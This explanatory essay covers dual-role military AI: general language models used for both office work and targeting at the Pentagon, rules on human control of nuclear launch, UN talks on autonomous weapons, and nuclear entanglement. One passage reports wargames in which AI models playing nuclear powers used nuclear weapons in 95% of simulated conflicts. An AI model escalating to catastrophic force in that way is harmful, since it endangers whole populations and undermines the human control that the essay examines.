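# Dual-role AI systems and the difficulty of drawing bright lines around high-stakes functions

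## How one AI model comes to serve both routine and critical functions

A dual-role AI system serves both routine and high-stakes functions, often through the same underlying model. A function is high-stakes if an error or misuse could cause grave and irreversible harm, such as warning of a nuclear attack or choosing targets for a strike. The US military already uses dual-role systems daily. Its staff fill out travel forms with a version of OpenAI's language model ChatGPT, and users of its main targeting platform have also worked with versions of ChatGPT.

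Governments, armed forces and AI companies have written many rules that bar AI from particular tasks or allow it only under certain conditions. These rules are easiest to apply when each system has one job, because banning the job then bans the system. When one model does both permitted and restricted jobs, someone has to work out which job it is doing.

### What makes a model general-purpose

The older kind of AI system does one task. According to Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, engineers build one by collecting inputs paired with correct answers for a chosen task and training a model to reproduce the answers, hoping that it will also get new cases right. To build a radar classifier, for example, they gather radar returns, label each with the object that caused it (an aircraft, a missile, a flock of birds) and train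 the model to supply the label. They can easily test it by holding back some labelled returns and counting its errors on them. But the finished classifier can only pick labels from a fixed list. Drafting a memo or reading a satellite photograph would require new data and usually a new model. Engineers sometimes adapt a trained model to a closely related task, though Wang and colleagues say that rebuilding is commonly simpler.

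Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to intelligence, began with a model that detected one specific object. According to Lawfare, a colleague of the programme's founder paid a start-up $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video. The resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever the object appeared.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task without its developers rebuilding it for each. Familiar examples are large language models such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them by self-supervision, which means hiding words in a vast body of text and training the model to fill the gaps, or to predict the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer. To do this well on arbitrary text, the model has to learn an internal representation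 of how words and subjects relate, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained to do.

Moving such a model to a new task therefore takes little work. A user can write a different instruction, called a prompt. If that falls short, an engineer can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the new task. Wang and colleagues point out that the person who fine-tunes a model need not know how the original developer built it. The developer may also be unaware that anyone has fine-tuned the model, or for what task.

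Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed how much work it takes to fit a commercial model into a protected classified system. That work is done once per network, and after that each new task on the network needs only another prompt. Running a large model also takes computing power, which the Pentagon lacks, and its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wants models of the right size for each purpose. If the shortage lasts, some work may move back to smaller, specialised models, which would make it easier to draw lines based on use, but adoption figures so far suggest the opposite trend.

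### How such a model reaches military work

GenAI.mil is the office platform for commercial AI at the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). It opened in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilians and contractors, with Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the ChatGPT version supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. In late September, a Pentagon official said 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher official figure from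 the same days, and the two figures conflict unless the officials were counting different things. On either figure, more than half the workforce has used the platform.

Most, but not all, of this is office work. Stanley's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), described agents on GenAI.mil, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Some search the US Code, and others give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A staff officer who asked one of the legal guidance agents whether a certain bridge was a lawful target would bring an office tool close to a targeting decision without any change to the software.

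General models also run on classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on these networks "for lawful operational use", a phrase that relates to a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, which the trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The department intends the AI to support warfighting, intelligence and its own administration.

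Contractors also supply the models inside their own software. The data company Palantir builds Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence onto one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the system's parts. Computer-vision models, often trained for set tasks like the radar classifier, mark possible targets in the images. A separate Palantir layer connects the platform to a general language model from an AI company. Analysts can question that model in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. It also supports the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target the software has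 detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the strike from the same interface.

Claude was the language model in Maven until the contract dispute. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 Palantir's Maven work had moved to other suppliers, and Michael was comparing users' reactions to ChatGPT and Grok. The platform barely depended on which general model it used.

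Maven is spreading into routine work while the office platform touches on targeting. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports that the number of Maven users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, during the US war with Iran, and that Stanley credits the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley now wants to bring supply chains and logistics into the same data architecture. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports the AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems.

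Drawing the line around the network instead of the model would not separate routine work from critical work, because Maven supports both disclosure paperwork and targeting on the classified side. Suppliers and security levels do differ between GenAI.mil and the classified systems, but that boundary separates secret data from other data. The developer is also poorly placed to draw the line. Wang and colleagues observe that the builder of a single-task system usually works with the customer and knows the final use, whereas a general model passes from developer to integrator to user, and the developer can hardly foresee where it ends up.

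### Decision support, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Decision-support software such as Maven gathers, ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate handwritten decision trees. Today developers train them on data. The software assembles a picture from scattered reports, then generates and ranks options, and vendors now offer language models that write the briefing as well. Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander, wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted in a study by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cuts hours or days of work to seconds.

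An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Recognition software is decision support if it marks a vehicle on a screen and an officer then orders the strike, but the same software is part of an autonomous weapon if it runs on a drone that fires on what it recognises. The model can be identical in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the model could not tell how it was being used.

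Nuclear command and control is the authority, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning and advice on nuclear weapons and have their orders carried out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. US doctrine uses NC2 for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 (the third C is communications) for the means, such as facilities, equipment, procedures and people. NC2 has five functions. The right-hand column below illustrates what a language model could do in each, and does not describe current practice.

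| Function | What it covers in US doctrine | Work a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Drafting a maintenance schedule |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for using nuclear weapons | Checking a draft plan against guidance |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Summarising satellite and radar reports |
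| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on using nuclear weapons | Condensing the options for advisers |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Putting an order into its set format |

Nuclear command and control includes both routine functions, such as maintenance scheduling, and critical ones, such as launch orders. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates of more than 200 separate systems in the US arrangement, most of which also serve conventional missions, which specialists call entanglement.

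Experts disagree on how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought integration was highly likely to be under way. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal NC2 decisions. Saltini and colleagues rely mainly on modernisation plans and on research agreements between AI companies and the US weapons laboratories, which are far from showing that a model is in use in a warning centre. Shanahan worries more about language models outside the nuclear system, whose outputs may feed into nuclear planning without anyone labelling them.

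### Rules, standards and how a line fails

A rule on AI can apply to the model or to what people do with it. Wang and colleagues argue for regulating use in most cases. General models share no purpose, so a regulator who writes one rule for all of them has to rely on technical measures such as model size or the amount of computation in training, which are easy to count but are poor measures of harm. A use-based rule permits, restricts or forbids a purpose, whatever model is used. Wood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about military AI. They argue that debate should address particular systems and applications, because people can rarely tell from a system alone whether a given use is permissible. The practical weakness of use-based rules is that they work only if somebody can see the use, whereas anyone can check a figure for computation once a developer has disclosed it.

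Use-based rules can be bright lines or standards. A bright line, such as a speed limit, depends on one easily recognised fact and leaves little to judgment. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, calls for judgment case by case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing: lawmakers settle the content of a bright line before anyone acts, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. "No AI model may send a launch order" is a bright line. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons contains a standard, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People know in advance where they stand with a bright line, and an outsider can check it. A standard can take account of facts that nobody foresaw, but everyone is left unsure until someone has ruled.

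Bright lines go wrong because they use an easily checked fact as a stand-in for the harm that lawmakers care about. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer centred his account of rules on this problem, arguing that a rule rests on a generalisation that will not hold in every case.

A bright line sometimes covers harmless cases. Wang and colleagues give the example of a threshold on computing power that is meant for dangerous models but would also cover climate modelling. Similarly, a ban on language models anywhere in nuclear command and control would forbid using one for the maintenance schedule in the table above.

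A bright line can also miss harmful cases, just as the same computing threshold would miss a small model that spreads misinformation. People may also change what they do to avoid a rule. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, producing commercially similar crops that may carry equal or greater risks.

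A bright line can also fail because whoever interprets it can move it. Suppose a rule bars language models from "nuclear systems", and a satellite feed serves conventional units every day and the nuclear headquarters in a crisis. Someone has to decide whether the feed counts. Shanahan notes that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a very large number of networks and sensors that feed the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. If the command that wants to use the model also draws up the list of nuclear systems, it can narrow the rule without changing its wording. Standards are more vulnerable to this than bright lines, because someone has to decide what a word like "appropriate" means, but a bright line still depends on how its key term is defined.

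### A missile brigade with two kinds of missile

In this invented example, a country has a missile brigade whose launchers can carry conventional or nuclear missiles, and the two look alike from above. During a crisis, a general-purpose model on a US classified network reads the night's satellite and radar reports on the brigade and writes a one-page summary. According to the summary, six launchers have left their base, along with a vehicle that carries warheads. The radar analyst had called it a "possible" warhead vehicle, but the model left out "possible".

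At six in the morning, a conventional targeting staff reads an AI-written page to find out where another country's launchers are. A word is missing from the page, but it hardly matters for that purpose. At noon, nuclear advisers read the same page as they judge whether that country is preparing a nuclear strike, and for them the missing word may matter more than anything else on it. The model has served both groups without anyone prompting it again, moving it to another system or changing its task.

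None of this needs exotic technology. Maven can already sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries, according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited by Breaking Defense. The page began as decision support for conventional targeting and became part of nuclear situation monitoring, and perhaps of nuclear decision-making, although only its reader changed. The following sections test each proposed rule against this case.

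## The view that a few final decisions can be reserved for humans

People who hold this view would let the model in the missile-brigade example write its page. They would also let it draft maintenance schedules, compare war plans and sort satellite images. They require only that a human take the final step of launching a nuclear weapon or firing at a person.

### Why guard only the last step

People can easily tell when the rule applies, because a nuclear launch order is a distinct event. In the United States it starts with the president, passes through a short chain of officers and takes a set form, so each officer can know whether a person or a program issued it. Officials don't have to define which systems count as "nuclear systems", as they would if they banned language models from all such systems.

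Rivals can also adopt the same rule without giving up much. A government that promises to keep a person at the point of launch doesn't have to describe its warning network, slow down its analysts or admit inspectors. It also benefits when the other side makes the same promise, because a government that thinks its rival has handed launch authority to software has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Shanahan argues that the perception of reduced human oversight could be destabilising, whether or not it is accurate.

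Reserving only the final decisions for humans would also preserve useful applications of AI that a ban on AI anywhere near nuclear weapons would give up. Shanahan reports that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear forces also see ways it could reduce tensions, such as more reliable early warning and better monitoring of arms-control agreements. He expects it to be highly valuable, at little risk, in warhead safety and security.

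The last argument is that a person who makes the final decision can be held legally responsible for it. If an officer gives an order, a court or a parliament can later ask that officer to account for it. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, the negotiators' draft of December 2025 says that states and individuals remain responsible at all times because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

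### AI in nuclear planning, but not in the decision

Some people who would reserve only the final decision for humans want to use AI in the work that informs it. Peters (2026), an acting director at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, accepts in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that no responsible nuclear power can hand the decision to a computer. But Peters wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to forecast how an enemy would react to American moves.

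Peters gives the example of a war with China in which US planners consider destroying a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons and want to know whether this would provoke a nuclear reply. He imagines a model that contains profiles of individual Chinese leaders, assumptions about China's goals, the forces on each side and an estimate of how much each side has at stake. It might return a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Planners would read that as roughly a one-in-eight chance of nuclear retaliation.

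In his other case, the president has already ordered a nuclear response to a Chinese first strike. The commander gives the model several strike options and asks which is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to lead to a full-scale exchange. In both cases, the model's answer would be one input among several.

The percentages are invented for illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone could test real ones. A weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, but the United States and China have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no similar record to check. Peters argues only that if models predict enemy reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. The one piece of evidence about models that he cites comes from wargames run at King's College London, where AI models playing nuclear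 powers used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts. Peters takes this as a reason to keep the decision with humans. It may also be a reason to distrust the forecasts, since a model that uses nuclear weapons when it plays one side could well predict that the other side will do the same.

Peters would also keep people in charge of courses of action and of "target sets", the lists of things to strike, so he draws the line somewhat earlier than the launch order. Under his rule, a commander could still ask a model to rank options as long as an officer picks from the ranking, though the value of that choice depends on how far people defer to machine advice.

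The officers who run the US nuclear forces take a similar position. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and opposes unconstrained use of AI in nuclear operations, collects other such statements in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024 the command's head spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". In March 2026 the current commander said AI was now integral to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data.

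The 2026 statement comes from a passage about training an "AI-first" workforce, and the command has plenty of office work, so the statement doesn't show that a missile-warning centre uses a model. But none of these officers treats the analysis that precedes a decision as off limits to AI, and the officer who made the 2024 remark looked forward to more of the entanglement that makes the missile-brigade example possible.

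### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

Governments have worded the promise of human control in several ways, which differ in how much of the process before a launch they cover.

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Shanahan notes, they promised that people would control and take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a national decision to use nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy and did not mention AI. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published later that year, had almost the same wording and included the phrase "in the loop" to describe the human role.

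In February 2023 the US State Department published a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of good practices that it invited other governments to endorse. The draft contained the 2022 wording, but according to Shanahan, the final version has no reference to nuclear weapons. Most of the governments that Washington hoped would sign own no nuclear weapons, which may have made the clause easy to drop. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one that it, Britain and France had made.

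In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework on AI for national-security agencies. Among other prohibited uses, it bars agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The framework takes this wording from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and makes it a direct prohibition on AI. The prohibition binds only US agencies, and a later president can replace it.

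In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan reads this as covering both the authorisation and the execution of a launch, though the quoted words refer only to the decision. The statement isn't binding, and Shanahan leaves open whether later administrations will uphold it.

In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three areas of concern: the functioning of the weapons, the verification of orders from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action in executing the president's decisions. The provision sets no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 did not pass. It would have denied funding to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful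 human control.

| Text | Who made the commitment | What people must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | US, for others to endorse | The same wording, absent from the final version |
| National-security AI framework, October 2024 | US agencies | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
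| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act, December 2024 | US | Positive human actions in executing the president's decisions |

Countries without nuclear weapons have since pressed for more. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with the United States and Russia voting against. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), they warned about AI in command, communication and "early warning systems", which includes systems that inform human decisions. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

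The nuclear powers have been willing to make this promise alone or in small groups, but much less willing to accept it when other states call for it. Part of the reason may be that the 75 states combined their call with a demand to end reliance on nuclear weapons altogether.

### Where each wording leaves the missile brigade

If only execution is reserved for humans, nothing in the missile-brigade example breaks a rule. The nuclear advisers have a summary by noon that omits the word "possible", but nobody has launched anything.

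The line would start to matter only if the president decided to respond and the same model put the order into its set format. An officer who then read, checked and sent the order would have taken positive action, but no person would have done so if the software sent it as soon as it had filled in the form. The officers on duty could tell which had happened, and so could an investigator with access to the command's records.

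A line drawn at "informing and executing" extends back to noon, but the 2022 paper and the 2024 framework do not keep AI out of informing. They require human involvement in the actions that are *critical* to it. Writing the page is plainly not such an action at six, when its only readers are planning a conventional mission. At noon it may be, although the page has not changed.

It is also unclear what would count as involvement. A radar analyst wrote the original report, and human advisers read the summary. If any human contact is enough, the rule is satisfied and the error goes through. If a person must compare the summary with the radar report before nuclear advisers see it, that person would probably catch the missing word. But then somebody has to know which pages will matter, and the targeting staff at six had no reason to think that theirs would. The narrower wording is close to a bright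 line but does not cover the missing word. The wider wording covers the real danger in the example, but it is a standard, because someone has to interpret "critical" and "involvement".

The difference between deciding and executing also matters. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. If leaders switched it on in a crisis, the system would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. In most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would then have made the final decision on whether to launch.

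If the crew had orders to fire whenever the system reported that its conditions were met, people would execute the launch but a machine would determine when. That would satisfy the principle of positive human action in execution but would be hard to reconcile with human control over the decision. Conversely, a leader could decide to launch and software could then carry the order all the way to the missiles. The wording of the Biden-Xi statement does not exclude this. A government that wanted to rule out both arrangements would need to name both the decision and its execution.

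### Autonomous weapons: the American test

The main US text on weapons that fire at people or vehicles is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself, even when an operator supervises it and can override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

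The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

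At UN talks in 2018, US diplomats explained what the directive means by "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. They said that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and that a human need not control the weapon manually. A commander might exercise all the required judgment hours before the weapon fires, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. This interpretation doesn't reserve the last step for a human, so it is a mistake to cite the directive as a ban on killer robots.

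### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on what the parties called "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be legally binding.

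The resulting definition is close to the American one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person set the characteristics of its targets beforehand.

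The final text defines a system by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's session, the chair said the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Defining systems by capability helps with dual-role equipment, because a drone with manual and self-targeting modes is covered even if its owner bought it for the manual mode.

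The chair also distinguished a *specific group of targets* from a *class* of targets. Personnel who single out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves. If they give the weapon a category and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon.

In the missile brigade example, the conventional staff uses the model's page at six in the morning to find launchers. An officer might send drones against the six launchers that left the base, or might send drones to search a forest and destroy any launcher of that type, in which case the drones choose the targets. If the staff connected the model directly to the drones, so that a launcher mentioned on the page automatically became a target, the model and drones together would arguably form the draft's "functionally integrated combination". As long as a planner reads the page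 and picks the targets, the model stays outside the definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, comes closest to proposing a ban on the last step. In a paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The table applies the three approaches to the brigade.

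| What the attackers do | Directive 3000.09 | UN experts' definition | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer selects six launchers and drones strike those six | Semi-autonomous | On the chair's reading, not autonomous | No ban |
| Drones search a forest and strike any launcher of that type | Autonomous: review, "appropriate" judgment | Autonomous | Allowed, since a launcher is military by nature |
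| Drones search for the soldiers guarding the launchers | Autonomous: review, "appropriate" judgment | Autonomous | Prohibited |

Neither family of rules deals well with a danger in the second row. Nobody can tell the brigade's nuclear launchers from its conventional ones by sight, so drones that choose which launchers to attack could destroy part of another country's nuclear force in a conventional operation, without any person having decided to attack nuclear weapons. This would break no promise about human control of nuclear launch, because the attacking side would not have launched a nuclear weapon. The ICRC proposal would not prevent it either. The 2025 working draft comes nearest, because it advises limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon may undertake by itself. A commander who followed it could exclude dual-capable launchers as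 a type of target.

The wording for the human role has proved harder to settle than the definition. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the American directive mentions only judgment. The report that the group adopted in September 2026 kept both ideas, but Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others weakened. The report dropped references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the legal standard from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict.

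Several governments limited what the remaining wording would commit them to. Türkiye's delegate said that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of armed conflict and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia's delegate took the same position a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He or she said that Russia considers human control important, wants each state to choose the forms and methods, and sees no convincing case for new limits. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted a protocol that would draw "the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

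The parties took up the report at a review conference in November 2026. By then, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, about 100 countries favoured legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this proposal failed and that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It is still undecided whether the accord would be binding. Some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the convention, where one country could not hold up the rest. Such a process would attract many states, since Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution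 on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the states that already build these weapons might well stay away.

### A ban on what nobody plans to do

Critics of the narrow nuclear line point out that it forbids something no government intends to do. Much of their evidence comes from Shanahan, who supports human control of launch. He found no nuclear state that plans to automate launch authority, and he called such automation a well-understood risk that is fairly easy to prohibit. He objects that agreement on this point "overshadows" a harder problem, the influence of AI on what leaders believe when they decide. A government could keep every promise in the first table and still go to war because its leaders relied on a page with a word missing.

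Supporters can accept all of this and still want the ban. Plans change, and Shanahan himself expects that without agreements or norms a state becomes more likely to bring AI into these systems. Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared a strike that would leave nobody to give the order to retaliate, and a government with the same fear today has far better software. Where leaders might have only minutes to respond to a warning, the states that feel least secure will be the most tempted to automate. A promise made now could also offer reassurance when little else does, since New START, the last treaty that capped the US and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026.

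The history of the autonomous-weapons talks is the supporters' best evidence. Armies were already working on weapons that pick their own targets when diplomats began to discuss them, and more than a decade of talks has produced a definition and a plan to keep talking. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (September 2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force without human intervention. Reserving the decision to use force for humans would now require those countries to give up a capability, and they have resisted it. Biden and Xi could agree in a sentence to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither country had to give anything up. If governments wait until someone has automated part of a launch system, agreement will probably be much harder.

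It is reasonable to worry that a minimum will crowd out stronger rules, and the record so far is mixed. In October 2024 the United States kept the wider wording, "informing and executing", in its own framework. A few weeks later it settled for narrower wording with China, but this did not displace the stricter rule at home. Congress then chose the narrower idea of execution for the statute, which left the wider wording in a framework that any president can withdraw.

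## The view that rules must cover everything that feeds a nuclear decision

The 2022 working paper and the 2024 US framework require human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, as well as to carrying it out. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes the same wording from US Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress. People who favour broader rules take "informing" seriously and want controls on the sensors, intelligence reports and software that shape what leaders believe long before anyone considers a launch.

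Few supporters of this view would ban AI from everything that feeds a nuclear decision. Most want governments to find out where AI is in use, test it, label what it writes, and keep it out of any role where its failure could be catastrophic. Little of this exists yet. In March 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found no governance framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and noted that existing initiatives concentrate on human control of the decision to use them.

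The argument for broader rules began before language models, with research on how a conventional war could turn nuclear when conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same equipment.

### How nuclear and conventional forces came to share equipment

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done much of this research. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of entanglement. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that takes either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some Chinese bases run both nuclear and conventional missile brigades. New conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces and the networks that control them.

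Warning systems are the form of entanglement most directly relevant to AI, because they produce information. The United States built its early-warning satellites during the Cold War to detect the heat of Soviet missile launches. Their infrared sensors can also detect the exhaust of shorter-range conventional missiles, and US forces now use the satellites to warn troops abroad and prepare defences against those missiles as well. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of the information available to leaders in a crisis, attributes this wider use to convenience, lower costs and flexibility. In past conventional conflicts, attacking these satellites was highly escalatory and therefore off limits. Now that they help in conventional fighting, an enemy has an ordinary military reason to attack them.

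Ground radars have changed in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment noted in a 2017 study that US radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska warn of missile attacks and also support missile defence. It concluded that conventional Russian strikes on them would be "feasible but potentially escalatory".

A 2011 US military instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law, explains how one set of satellites serves both regional defence and nuclear decisions. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it. A control station in Colorado receives the satellite data and sends warnings for regional commanders over one network and warnings of an attack on North America over another, which works to a different standard. Regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed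 because a short-range missile can land within minutes. Warnings that could lead to a nuclear decision have to be unambiguous, so an infrared reading that is good enough for an air-defence crew in the Gulf may not be good enough for the president.

### Three routes from a conventional war to a nuclear one

In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses "incidental attack" for a strike on shared equipment that is intended to win the conventional war but also weakens the enemy's control of its nuclear forces. Acton identifies three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use.

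*Crisis instability* arises when a country fears that its nuclear weapons could be destroyed. Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States destroys one of the radars. Russia is now less able to detect incoming missiles and cannot tell whether the United States intended that. It disperses its mobile missiles and puts bombers on alert to protect them. American officials see this and suspect that Russia is preparing to use nuclear weapons first. In extreme circumstances, according to Acton and colleagues, Russia might launch a limited nuclear strike to frighten the United States into backing down. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but it might also disperse its missiles, and the United States could misread that too.

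*Misinterpreted warning* can affect even a country that has little fear of losing its arsenal, such as the United States at present. Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, in which Russia attacks US early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past missile defences in Europe. American officials mistake this for the first move of a nuclear attack, because a country planning one would also want to blind those satellites.

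The *damage-limitation window* can cause escalation even if nobody makes that mistake. US strategy includes plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them and intercepting some of the rest. Finding mobile launchers in time takes very good sensors and communications. If a conventional war is wearing these down, US leaders may worry that they will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war, even if they still think one is unlikely. They might then strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory or issue nuclear threats.

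Critics pointed out that the United States probably could not disarm Russia or China. Acton (2018) agrees in a preface added to *Escalation Through Entanglement*. This route to escalation only requires leaders to be reluctant to give up the option of trying, perhaps because they don't know how poorly it would work.

On each route, someone has to infer an enemy's intentions from incomplete evidence. The nuclear risk therefore depends partly on the quality of that evidence and of the summaries that leaders read.

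### Decades without nuclear escalation

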